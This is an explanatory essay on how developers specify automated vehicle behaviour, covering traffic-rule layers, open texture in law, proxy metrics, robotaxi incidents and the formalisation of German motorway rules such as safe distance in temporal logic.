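# Specifying how automated vehicles should drive: traffic rules, proxy metrics and the limits of both

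## What it means to specify how a vehicle should drive

An automated vehicle has a driving system that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under stated conditions. A car with driver assistance may steer and brake for long stretches, but a human remains responsible for the drive. The usual way to distinguish the two is a scale of levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* that the human driver is responsible for manoeuvring through traffic up to Level 2, and that the driving system takes over that responsibility under specified conditions from Level 3 upward. Makers of driver assistance must therefore show that the system and its driver work safely together, while makers of an automated vehicle must show that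 the vehicle behaves safely among everybody else on the road. To do that, they first have to state which behaviour they want.

### The driving task and its limits

Suppose a delivery van has stopped with its hazard lights on, on a street with one lane in each direction and a solid line down the middle. A car behind the van cannot get past without crossing the line.

Engineers commonly divide the software's work into four jobs. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, here a stationary van, a solid line and an oncoming car. Prediction estimates what happens next, such as whether the van will pull off, when the oncoming car will arrive, and whether somebody will step out from behind the van. Planning selects a path and a speed, here by choosing whether to wait, creep forward for a better view,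 or go round the van. Control turns the selected path into steering, braking and acceleration. Some developers train one neural network to do several of these jobs at once, which blurs the boundaries between them, but the system must still do all four.

A made-up but realistic example shows how little room for error there is. Suppose the automated car needs 20 metres to get round the van and back into its lane, and averages 4 metres a second. The manoeuvre takes five seconds, during which an oncoming car at 30 miles an hour covers about 67 metres. Even with no safety margin, the oncoming car must be at least 87 metres away when the manoeuvre begins (its own 67 plus the automated car's 20).

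Developers design each driving system to work in a limited set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, called its operational design domain. The street with the van might be inside that domain on a clear afternoon but outside it in thick fog, when the sensors cannot reach 87 metres.

Passengers already ride in driverless cars within such limits. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sold about 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week across 15 American markets in 2026, according to *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report. Its competitors Motional, Tesla and Zoox are also expanding in American cities, according to the same article. In China, Baidu began selling driverless rides in 2022.

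The limits can also change, and sometimes they shrink. Waymo had extended its service to freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets but continued normal service on California's surface streets. A regulator's order changes where the cars may drive, while the operational design domain describes where their makers designed them to drive, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Before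 it reconsiders, the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and a freeway system that cannot do this was arguably never designed for real freeway conditions.

### Specifications, and three ways for them to fail

A specification is a statement of what a system should do, precise enough to build to or test against. "Drive considerately past obstructions" is too vague to be a specification, since two engineers could build quite different cars from it and both claim success. For driving, Salem and colleagues define a behaviour specification as a consistent set of requirements that set out which manoeuvres a vehicle may perform under specified conditions.

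Consistency is the most demanding requirement in that definition because people want different things from the car. The passenger behind the van wants to get moving, the oncoming driver wants an empty lane, and the courier wants to climb out without being hit. Salem and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian crossing, where passengers might expect the car to stop only if a collision is imminent, whereas pedestrians might expect it to slow down early and respect their right of way. Developers have to settle such conflicts in advance, for a whole class of situations. They also cannot list every condition that the car will meet, so they rely on assumptions for the rest. For example, they might assume that a van with its hazard lights on will stay where it is for the next ten seconds, which is reasonable but will sometimes be false.

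Human drivers never had to write any of this down. If two of them collide beside the van, an insurer or a court works out afterwards who should have done what. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) quotes an interview with a computer scientist at a self-driving company who found this arrangement useless for a robotic car and said, "Tell me in advance!"

Telling the car in advance how to drive can go wrong in three ways, and the example of the van illustrates all of them. First, the specification can be incomplete. Suppose the developers wrote that the car must keep to its lane, must not cross a solid line, and must stop behind a stationary vehicle. The car stops behind the van, but the van does not move, and the developers did not specify what the car should do then.

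Suppose instead that the developers did think of the case, and wrote that after ten seconds the car may cross the line if no oncoming vehicle is within 60 metres. The specification is now complete for this scene, but it is wrong because the manoeuvre needs 87 metres. A car could follow it exactly and still collide head-on with an oncoming vehicle.

Or suppose they wrote 100 metres, which is adequate for this street, but the perception software places an oncoming car at 110 metres when it is at 70. Here the specification is right, but the vehicle fails to meet it.

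These faults differ in their remedies and in how likely they are to be found before somebody gets hurt. A test compares what the car does with what the specification requires, so testers can catch the misjudged distance but not the 60-metre rule, because a car that obeys the rule passes. They will notice the missing case only if somebody thinks of staging a van that stays put. An international standard, ISO 21448, requires developers to look for insufficiencies in the specification as well as in the machinery, but Salem and colleagues point out that it gives no guidance on how to write the specification or conduct the search.

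The three faults are harder to tell apart in real incidents than in theory. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis after a series of incidents in freeway construction zones, including five in Phoenix on 19 April and one on 18 May in which seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Jacobs, in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, quotes the company's explanation to the federal safety regulator that the system was wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. If the system failed to recognise the cones, it looks as though the vehicle did not meet a sound specification. Bad priorities look like a wrong specification, unless the engineers specified good ones and the software did not follow them. An outsider cannot tell from the filing which it was,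 and the "and/or" suggests that the company either could not separate the causes or saw no need to. Its planned software update covered both how the car detects construction zones and how it behaves after detecting them. CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, noted that the November incidents came after corrective measures, so the diagnosis or the fix was at least partly inadequate.

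### Four layers of road rules

An engineer specifying how the van should drive might start with the rules of the road. Tennant and colleagues, who worked mainly from Britain's Highway Code, sort these into four layers: physical limits on what a driver can do, legal rules about what a driver must do, advisory guidance about what a driver should do, and social norms, or what drivers tend to do.

The physical layer contains the width of the car, the width of the gap beside the van, and the 87 metres. Laws cannot change these measurements, and a specification that ignores them is wrong even if the rest of it is correct.

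The legal layer includes a duty not to cross a solid line. Jurisdictions commonly attach exceptions, often for passing a stationary obstruction, but the wording varies and leaves some borderline cases unclear. Rules in the Highway Code that use the word "must" are legal requirements, and a driver who breaks one commits an offence. Even a driver who is allowed to cross the line commits an offence under British law by doing so without due care and attention.

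The advisory layer consists of the Code's "should" rules. Drivers should use their judgement and adapt their speed to the conditions, which here means going slowly past a van that may hide a pedestrian. Ignoring this advice is not in itself an offence, but it may count as evidence against the driver in court. An engineer therefore cannot treat the advice as optional in the way that a preference for smooth acceleration is.

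Drivers also follow social norms. A driver stuck behind the van will usually wait a moment, look, and go round, and an oncoming driver may slow down and flash the headlights to let the other through. The Highway Code advises drivers to flash only to let other road users know they are there, but Tennant and colleagues observe that British drivers routinely flash to invite others to proceed. An automated car that follows the Code would treat the flash as a warning and stay put. If the flash was an invitation, the car would hold up both its passenger and the oncoming driver.

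Human drivers handle these gaps between the layers with common sense, and the police and courts step in when that fails. Some researchers want to close the gaps with written rules. Tennant and colleagues cite a 2019 proposal by academics and a self-driving company for a complete, machine-readable "Digital Highway Code", which would clarify, among other things, when a vehicle may cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction. They see some merit in the idea because it would make exact minimum passing distances enforceable for the first time. But they worry that software tends to merge the four layers into one, make flexible rules rigid, and standardise practices that differ from place to place.

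In the van example, once a company has written "wait ten seconds, then cross if 100 metres are clear", a habit that used to vary with the street and the driver becomes a threshold that every car in the fleet applies to every van. The threshold may well be safer than the habit, but it is not obvious that an engineer should be the one to choose the ten seconds.

### Proxy metrics and the scope of the problem

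Developers and regulators need to specify how a vehicle should drive and also find out whether the resulting driving is good. They can't measure good driving directly, so they use proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities that stand in for such goals. For instance, the number of hard stops per thousand miles is a plausible proxy for caution, because a driver who looks well ahead seldom needs to brake hard.

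A proxy metric tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. For example, engineers who want to reduce the number of hard stops can easily do so by making the software brake less firmly. The count will then fall, even though the car now brakes too gently to avoid hitting a courier who steps out from behind a van.

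So far the van has been a problem for one car. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that designers face a wider question, which he called sociotechnical specification. A sociotechnical system, such as road transport, is one whose behaviour depends jointly on technology, people, institutions and physical infrastructure. Sociotechnical specification means deciding which features of that system, and of its social setting, count as part of the design problem. Gilbert, Snoswell, Dennis, McAllister and Wu (2022), in *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe it as the need to distinguish which features of the transportation system are in or out of scope for the vehicles' development. Everyone would put the 87 metres in scope. It is less clear whether to include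 the queue behind the waiting car, the bus in that queue, or the lack of a loading bay that left the van in the lane. One car that waits too long is a nuisance, but a large fleet following the same rule affects how traffic flows through the city. In his summary of the 2022 paper, Gilbert complains that designers tend to regard such effects as someone else's responsibility.

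## Why a traffic rule is not a complete instruction

A designer who leaves the queue, the bus and the missing loading bay out of scope still has to find out what one car may do about one van. Traffic law binds every driver on the street, but its text does not settle how to drive. The argument for this has three premises: the words in traffic rules have unclear boundaries, the rules have unwritten exceptions, and obeying a rule to the letter sometimes defeats its purpose. If all three hold, an engineer who translated every rule perfectly into software would still have to decide much that the law leaves open.

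### Vague words and open texture

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart wrote that a word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases around it. Lawyers call this property open texture. Even carefully drafted rules have it, because nobody can foresee everything that people will bring to a park.

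The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which recommend law reform in Britain, used Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park to show how lawyers and engineers misunderstand each other. In their consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2018), an engineer asks for a definition of "vehicle" and a lawyer offers "any wheeled conveyance used to transport a person". The engineer concludes that the park has banned pushchairs. The lawyer disagrees, because parks generally allow pushchairs and a park that wanted to ban them would have done so explicitly. Lawyers normally read a definition in light of the rule's purpose, as this one does, but an engineer can't learn how to do that from the definition.

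Many road rules are vaguely worded. *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road for Automated Driving* (Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2023) lists phrases that are too ambiguous to test a driving system against, including "slow down" (to what speed?), "road is clear ahead" (for the stopping distance, or further?), "only when necessary" and "when it is safe to do so".

"Slow down" is vague, but a number can replace it and will work even if it is a little arbitrary. "When it is safe to do so" is harder to specify. For the car waiting behind the delivery van, going round is plainly safe if the road is empty for half a mile, and plainly unsafe if a lorry is 40 metres away. The answer is less clear if an oncoming car is 95 metres away, eight more than the manoeuvre needs. Measuring the distance to the centimetre would not settle whether that margin is safe, because the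 answer depends on how much risk the oncoming driver should have to bear so that somebody else can get moving, which no fact about the street can determine.

Even words that look purely descriptive have open texture. Botham and Ellims (2020), in *Issues with Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, ask "what is a 'lane'?" to show how hard it is to define a system's behaviour in terms that a human would understand. Suppose an engineer defines a lane as the strip between two painted lines. The definition works on most motorways, but it doesn't help on a residential street without markings, and it is wrong where cones have closed the strip to traffic, as in the freeway construction zones that Waymo's cars entered. The engineer can add cones to the definition, but must then account for snow, which hides the lines so that drivers follow the tracks of the car ahead. Human drivers cope because they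 use "lane" to mean roughly "where traffic is supposed to go here", and no list of markings is likely to mean the same thing.

### Exceptions that nobody has listed

Some exceptions to traffic rules are written into the rules themselves. For instance, the orders that create British bus lanes let other vehicles enter for as long as necessary to avoid an accident. Many more exceptions exist only in what drivers do and how police and prosecutors react. The Highways Act 1835 makes it an offence in England to drive a carriage wilfully on a footpath, and it lists no exceptions. A newer offence, in the Road Traffic Act 1988, has an exception for saving life, putting out a fire or "any other like emergency", but there is very little case law on what that covers.

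The Law Commissions consider a case in which a child runs out in front of an automated car, too suddenly for the car to avoid the child by braking, and the pavement alongside looks empty. A human driver's priority would be to avoid the child. According to the Commissions, no prosecutor would bring a case under the 1835 Act against a driver who swerved onto the pavement, and a driver who failed to swerve might even be guilty of careless or dangerous driving. In practice, then, people accept exceptions to the ban on driving on the pavement that the 1835 Act does not state.

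English law has no general exception either. Judges have been wary of a necessity defence that would excuse anyone who broke a clear rule as the lesser of two evils, because they expect defendants to claim it too readily. Instead, prosecutors decide case by case, after the event, whether to prosecute.

The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales asked the public whether an automated car should ever be allowed to mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit, or edge through a group of pedestrians with some chance of injuring anyone who does not move. They published an analysis of the 178 responses in 2019.

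Of the 124 respondents who gave a view on whether an automated car should be allowed to mount the pavement, 70 (56%) would allow it to make way for an emergency vehicle and 64 (52%) would allow it to avoid a collision. Supporters mostly reasoned that an automated car should have the same options as a human driver. The road safety charity Brake accepted slow, safe moves for emergency vehicles but ruled out any sudden manoeuvre onto the pavement. In a poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 respondents (80%) said that automated vehicles should never mount the pavement, and one asked how a car could judge whether deaf or blind people were aware of what was happening. Some developers also wanted a ban, under which the car would brake as hard as it could and stay on the road. One stakeholder pointed out that nobody expects a tram to leave its rails to avoid a person on the track.

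British police guidelines recommend a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the speed limit by at least 10% plus 2 miles an hour, which comes to 35 in a 30 zone. About 60 of the 123 respondents said that an automated car should never speed, and a similar number would let it use this tolerance in some situations. When the RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 motorists, 85% would allow speeding in the interests of safety and 68% to keep traffic flowing. The Crown Prosecution Service objected that the tolerance concerns enforcement and gives nobody permission to exceed the limit. Transport Systems Catapult, a research agency, predicted that any tolerance would become the new limit as manufacturers competed to make their cars attractive. This seems likely, because software could hold a car at 35 continuously, whereas a human driver's speed drifts up to 35 and back down.

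The question of whether automated vehicles should be allowed to edge through pedestrians shocked many people, and one called it a "crazy question". Of 125 respondents, about 60 were strongly opposed and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions. The strongest support came from Charles Fox, who uses game theory to study encounters between automated vehicles and pedestrians. He argued that if people learn that a car will always yield, they will take priority over it every time and it will make no progress. The worry has some basis, because pedestrians in one trial knowingly obstructed automated minibuses once every three hours. The Freight Transport Association would allow edging towards people who are walking, but not towards people who are standing still. The Commissions had raised the case of a group gathered around a casualty in the road. A human driver would usually understand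 that scene at a glance, but a developer who allows edging as an exception to the rule has to anticipate the scene as a further exception.

The Commissions began with no preconceived ideas about these cases. Afterwards they called all three controversial and observed that speed limits divide society, which makes consensus difficult. Parliament later wrote a general benchmark, the careful and competent driver, into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The percentages are weak evidence of public opinion, because the respondents chose to take part. But many were insurers, police officers, engineers and safety campaigners who know the roads well. If even they disagree about the exceptions, engineers cannot simply rely on common sense to specify them.

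### Obeying a rule and defeating its purpose

The first premise alone would leave the core of each rule secure. If only unusual vehicles caused trouble in the park, the drafters could list them. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in 1958, imagined people who want to mount a wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by anyone's definition, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it, since it will not run anyone over. Deciding requires asking what the rule is for.

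Following rules literally can also bring a system to a halt. Tennant and colleagues mention working to rule, in which staff protest by following their contracts to the letter and so reveal how much of their ordinary work depends on improvisation. Similarly, a car that will not cross a solid line to pass a stopped delivery van holds up the traffic behind it.

A much worse case occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. As Fortune (2024) reports, the robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then classified the event as a side-impact collision and began to pull over while she was still pinned beneath it, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the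 company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise said it then hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes. Koopman (2024), a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his analysis of the crash on the two resulting reports.

Exponent's findings make it possible to separate what the robotaxi got wrong about the scene from what its programming then made it do. The IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports them in order. The robotaxi correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before that car hit her. Exponent attributed the robotaxi's collision with her to the other car, which had launched her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi then misclassified the impact as side-on, so it pulled over towards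 the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind that decision: the robotaxi lost the woman's location, misjudged which part of itself had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

According to Exponent, if the car had perceived the collision correctly, it would have made an emergency stop, and the woman would have been hit but not dragged. The software already contained a suitable response, so in this respect the misperception was to blame.

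If Cruise had programmed the car to stay put after any collision until a human had checked around and underneath it, the same misclassification would have been harmless. But a car that blocks a live lane after every scraped door may cause a second crash, so pulling over is a sensible default. A narrower rule would reduce that risk by holding the car still only when it has lost track of a pedestrian who was in front of it a moment ago. A human driver who had felt the bump and could no longer see the woman would probably have stayed put, whichever side of the car they thought had been hit.

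The crash therefore supports the third premise only in part. Pulling over was the company's programmed response rather than a traffic law, and it did harm because the car's description of the scene was false. The child in the road is a clearer example, because a car that obeys the 1835 Act may hit the child even if it perceives everything correctly. The Cruise case shows that a developer also has to decide how the car should act when its description of the scene may be wrong, since legislators wrote traffic law for drivers who can get out and look.

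### Whether amendment can close the gap

A sceptic might accept these points but object that they concern unusual cases. On this view, most rules, such as stopping at a red light or obeying a 30 limit, are clear in most cases, and legislators can amend the rest as problems come up.

McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, rewrote British road rules in structured English and then in Boolean logic (statements joined by "and", "or" and "not"). They used the results to examine whether the systems in three current vehicles could adhere to 23 of those rules. They concede that laws aimed at drivers use vague terms and take knowledge of the social world to apply, which makes them much harder to formalise than the technical regulations aimed at manufacturers. But some of the problems they raise need only a decision by legislators. The Highway Code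 tells drivers to use their mirrors effectively, which may be unnecessary for a car with rear-facing sensors, and somebody has to be responsible for children's seat belts once there is no driver.

Some traffic rules are less clear in practice than they look. The Law Commissions describe an American experiment in which a person drove at the speed limit for just over an hour while an onboard computer recorded the speed. The researchers gave the data to 52 programmers and asked each to write a program that counted the speeding offences. The programs found anywhere from 0 to 932. Much of the variation arose because the programmers allowed different tolerances and disagreed about when one offence ends and the next begins. The experiment also raised the question of whether a driver should slow down before a new speed sign or only after passing it.

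For driving, though, this result exaggerates the difficulty. The researchers had told some programmers to follow the letter of the law and others its intent, so part of the disagreement came from the instructions. Avoiding offences is also a different task from counting them, because developers can often keep a car well away from an unclear boundary. Nearly all of the programs would probably count no offences for a car that held 27 mph in a 30 mph zone.

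Choosing the most cautious option does not work where it would hold up other people. Driving three miles an hour slower makes little difference, but a car that treats every doubtful gap as unsafe never gets past the van, and one that yields to every pedestrian who might step out never leaves the car park. Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, told the Commissions that the safest vehicle "never leaves the garage".

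Rules that settle most cases also leave a fleet with many more unsettled situations than a single driver would face. If, purely for illustration, one ride in a thousand included such a situation, Waymo's 500,000 rides a week would include 500 of them. Transport Systems Catapult told the British government in 2017 that edge cases arise routinely on real roads.

Amending the rules could deal with many of these problems, and the most ambitious proposal for doing so is the Digital Highway Code. The Law Commissions accepted that it might be desirable but expected it to be extremely difficult to produce, because it would have to formalise exceptions that now depend on common sense, personal values and prosecutors' discretion. Transport Systems Catapult doubted that a complete and unambiguous code was achievable, but still saw value in a machine-readable Highway Code that a car could use as one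 layer of its decision-making, much as human drivers use the printed one.

Irvine and colleagues write each traffic rule as IF a condition holds, you MUST do something, UNLESS an exception applies. One of their sample rules requires a car that is overtaking to make sure that the road is clear ahead. The rule's structure is exact, but "clear ahead" is one of the phrases they call ambiguous earlier in the paper. They acknowledge that the format only sometimes produces rules that a test can verify. The UNLESS clause can include only exceptions that someone has thought of.

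In an interview with Posthuma (2025), *Traffic law must be completely overhauled for self-driving cars*, the legal researcher Nynke Vellinga concludes that Dutch traffic regulations are not equipped for these vehicles and that the entire system needs adapting. She is criticising the legal framework as a whole, so her conclusion does not show that any particular vague term would be hard to amend.

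The best-known study of the question, Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), also concerns Dutch law. Prakken examines how far that law has the features that traditionally cause trouble for computer models of law: exceptions, conflicts between rules, open texture and vagueness, changes in the rules, and the need for common-sense knowledge. Closing the gap by amending the rules is awkward because every car in a fleet has to adopt each amendment on the right day and in the right jurisdiction.

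Prakken, however, asks how to make a vehicle's behaviour conform to the law, and a vehicle can conform without deriving its behaviour from legal text. Human drivers do this all the time, and hardly any of them have read the Highways Act 1835. Automated cars may therefore still be able to drive lawfully even though the text does not determine how to drive. Developers need something besides the text, such as examples of good driving or safety margins, and somebody has to check the result against the law. McLachlan and colleagues take a compatible view from engineering. They argue that a car could not do the computation for legal reasoning in a split second, and they offer their tools to the engineers who design it instead.

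### Rules for applying rules

Adding rules about how to apply an unclear rule never produces a rule that applies itself, because each new rule contains words that somebody has to apply. Suppose the rule is "go round the van when it is safe", and a second rule defines "safe" as the road being clear for 100 metres. Someone must then decide whether the road is "clear" when a cyclist is close to the kerb, or when an oncoming car is signalling to turn off before it reaches the van. If signalling matters, a further rule has to deal with drivers who have forgotten to cancel an indicator.

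Philosophers associate this regress with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared a rule to a signpost, which does not by itself determine how a traveller should interpret it. Tennant and colleagues follow him in holding that the rules of the road do not fully determine how to act. They also cite the theorist Stanley Fish, who concluded that no set of rules could be explicit enough to cover every situation in a field of practice.

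If applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could apply any rule, yet drivers stop at red lights all day. Application must therefore end in something other than a rule. For Wittgenstein it ended in training and shared practice, and learner drivers do come to see that a gap is big enough without reciting a definition. In an automated car it ends in a computation. The software might estimate a 93% probability that the oncoming car will turn off, compare this with a threshold of 90%, and go. The regress argument shows that the wording of the rule did not select the 90%. An engineer chose that figure or a training process produced it, and a court might draw the line elsewhere. Irvine and colleagues note that researchers who formalised part of German traffic law call this the congruence problem, the question of whether a term has the same meaning in legal interpretation as in the system's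 implementation.

The regress applies equally to "stop at a red light" and to "drive considerately", so it cannot show which rules are unclear in practice, or how often. Further rules can still help. Hart thought that rules of interpretation could reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it, and "100 metres clear" certainly leaves less to argue about than "safe". Human judgement also rests on training that no rule spells out, so the regress gives no reason to think that software cannot learn to apply traffic rules as well as people do. That claim needs a separate argument about what the software's training lacks.

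## Translating traffic rules into logic

Software can check a traffic rule only if each term in the rule has a definition that a computer can evaluate. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) provides such definitions for German motorways.

The group, at the Technical University of Munich, works in four steps. It first collects the law relevant to a rule, including German regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws), court decisions and lawyers' advice. It then restates the rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers can check the interpretation before the group turns it into mathematics. Next it identifies the predicates the rule needs, which are statements about a traffic scene that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the car is in the leftmost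 lane". Many predicates contain a threshold, so someone has to choose a number at this point. Finally, the group combines the predicates into a formula and tests it on recorded traffic.

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic rules are imprecise because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, and that automated vehicles can apply precise rules because they record the traffic around them. Recordings do supply facts that used to be unavailable, such as the distance between two cars. But they don't establish whether a distance of, say, 14.2 metres was enough, and the group had to answer that kind of question itself.

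### Temporal operators

A predicate describes a single moment, whereas many traffic rules concern what happens before, after or for how long. Temporal logic is a formal language for such conditions. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then":

- G ("always"): the condition holds at every moment from now on.
- F ("eventually"): the condition holds at some later moment.
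- O ("once"): the condition held at some earlier moment.
- P ("previously"): the condition held at the moment just before this one.

For the car behind the delivery van, an engineer could write G(crossing the line ⇒ oncoming lane clear), which means that whenever the car is over the line, the oncoming lane must be clear. The engineer might also want the car back in its own lane within six seconds of crossing the line. Expressing this rule requires metric temporal logic, which attaches a time interval to an operator, as in F[0, 6 s](back in lane). The older linear temporal logic can express the order of events but not their duration, so a rule written in it can require a car to stop before it passes a stop line but not to stay stopped for three seconds.

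### The safe-distance rule, from statute to formula

Under section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations (in the copy published by DRK Landesverband Saarland, a branch of the German Red Cross), the distance to a vehicle in front must "as a rule" be large enough to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. The sentence contains no number, and "as a rule" allows for exceptions without naming any.

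The drafters could have specified a following distance in metres, as they did elsewhere in the same regulations. Drivers of vehicles allowed in wintry conditions without winter tyres must keep a distance in metres of at least half their speed in km/h, according to the text in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 35 I. Allgemeine Verkehrsregeln*. For ordinary driving, JUSLINE's *RS Lvwg 2021/4/22 LVwG-S-985/001-2020* (2021) summarises the Austrian courts' settled view that the minimum distance in metres is three tenths of the speed in km/h, or roughly what a car covers in one second.

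Maierhofer and colleagues restate the German rule in two parts. The car must keep enough distance from vehicles ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if they stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and takes that distance away, the car must recover it within a set time. Their formula, with the names of the predicates written out, is:

G( other vehicle in same lane **and** in front **and not** O[0, 3 s](cut-in begins) ⇒ car keeps safe distance )

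The car must be at a safe distance from any vehicle ahead of it in the same lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last three seconds. The formula for the start of a cut-in is true when the vehicle is cutting in now but was not doing so at the previous moment.

A further formula defines the safe distance:

$$d_{safe} = v_{own}\,t + \frac{v_{own}^2}{2a_{own}} - \frac{v_{lead}^2}{2a_{lead}}$$

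The first term is the distance the car covers at speed $v_{own}$ during its reaction time $t$. The second is the car's braking distance, which depends on its maximum deceleration, $a_{own}$. The third is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, which the formula subtracts because that vehicle keeps moving while it brakes.

Suppose a car and the vehicle ahead of it, the leader, both travel at 30 metres a second (108 km/h). Maierhofer and colleagues set the reaction time at 0.3 seconds, the car's maximum braking at 10 m/s² and the leader's at 10.5 m/s². The car then covers 9 metres while reacting and 45 metres while braking, and the leader needs 42.9 metres to stop, so the safe distance is about 11 metres. If the leader is travelling at 25 metres a second instead, the safe distance rises to 24 metres.

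None of the following parts of the formula appears in section 4(1).

| Part of the formula | Content | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Same lane | The two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common | The researchers' geometric definition |
| In front | The other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the car's front bumper | The researchers' geometric definition |
| Safe distance | Reaction distance plus the difference in braking distances | Earlier engineering papers on safe distance |
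| Car's hardest braking | 10 m/s² | Chosen by the researchers |
| Leader's hardest braking | 10.5 m/s² | Chosen, on the assumption that vehicles ahead can brake harder |
| Reaction time | 0.3 seconds | Chosen by the researchers |
| Cut-in exception | No distance required just after a cut-in begins | The researchers' restatement of the rule |
| Cutting in | The other vehicle straddles a lane line and points towards the car's lane | The researchers' geometric definition |
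| Recovery time | 3 seconds | Chosen by the researchers |

The paper calls its numerical values "user-defined", and the safe distance depends heavily on them. If the car can brake at only 8 m/s² while the leader can brake at 10.5, the safe distance at 108 km/h doubles from 11 metres to 22. A reaction time of one second, which is more realistic for a human, raises the original 11 metres to 32, almost exactly what the Austrian courts would require. The German sentence is compatible with all three distances. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds is defensible for an automated car, but its developers then have to show that the car achieves it, measured from when the leader's brakes take effect to when its own do.

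The formula needs the cut-in exception because without it a car would break the rule whenever another driver squeezed in ahead. Three seconds is usually more than enough time to restore the safe distance. If a car moving at the same speed cuts in 5 metres ahead at 108 km/h, gentle braking at 1 m/s² restores it in about a second and a half. The paper cites only section 4(1) and the Vienna Convention for this rule, and no court decision for the three seconds. German courts have ruled on a related excuse. Haufe's *A. Sicherheitsabstand* reports that drivers who blame a tailgater for pushing them too close to the car ahead usually fail, because the police video shows them too close for at least 300 to 400 metres. At 108 km/h that takes 10 seconds or more. Allowances of two, three or six seconds would all be well inside that limit, so these cases don't explain the choice of three.

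Defining the exception precisely also creates new edge cases. The definition of cutting in can cover a lorry that was ahead all along but drifts over the lane line and steers back. Each correction would give the car behind another three seconds in which the formula requires no following distance. A judge would probably reject that reading immediately, but a monitor evaluating the formula would apply it.

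### From proofs to recorded traffic

The Munich group's early work aimed to prove that vehicles obey traffic rules. In 2015 Rizaldi and Althoff, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote some of the Vienna Convention's rules for highways in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof). They were concerned with liability, and reasoned that if a maker could prove that its vehicle always satisfied the rules, nobody could hold the vehicle responsible for a collision.

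Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, first wrote the rules with abstract terms such as "safe distance", then replaced each term with a definition based on position, speed and acceleration. Isabelle checked the replacements and generated a program that monitors compliance. The proof that the program matches the definitions rules out a class of programming mistakes, but lawyers would still have to argue in a liability case that the court should accept those definitions.

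Three years later, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll wrote in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) that nobody had yet produced a consistent set of machine-readable rules for any one operational design domain. They proposed a method for studying the law and writing the results in linear temporal logic. Maierhofer and colleagues published nine rules for motorways in the same year. Besides safe distance, these cover unnecessary braking, speed, impeding traffic, stopping, overtaking on the right, reversing and U-turns, leaving a lane for emergency vehicles, and making room for joining vehicles.

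Some of these rules need many thresholds. German drivers may pass slower traffic on the right if the traffic on the left is congested and they go only slightly faster. The formula defines "slightly faster" as less than 20 km/h faster, and "congestion" as at least three vehicles ahead in a lane at no more than 10 km/h. It defines slow-moving traffic (30 km/h) and a queue (60 km/h) separately. The paper cites a legal commentary for this rule, so some of the figures may reflect case law, but it lists them as user-defined along with the rest.

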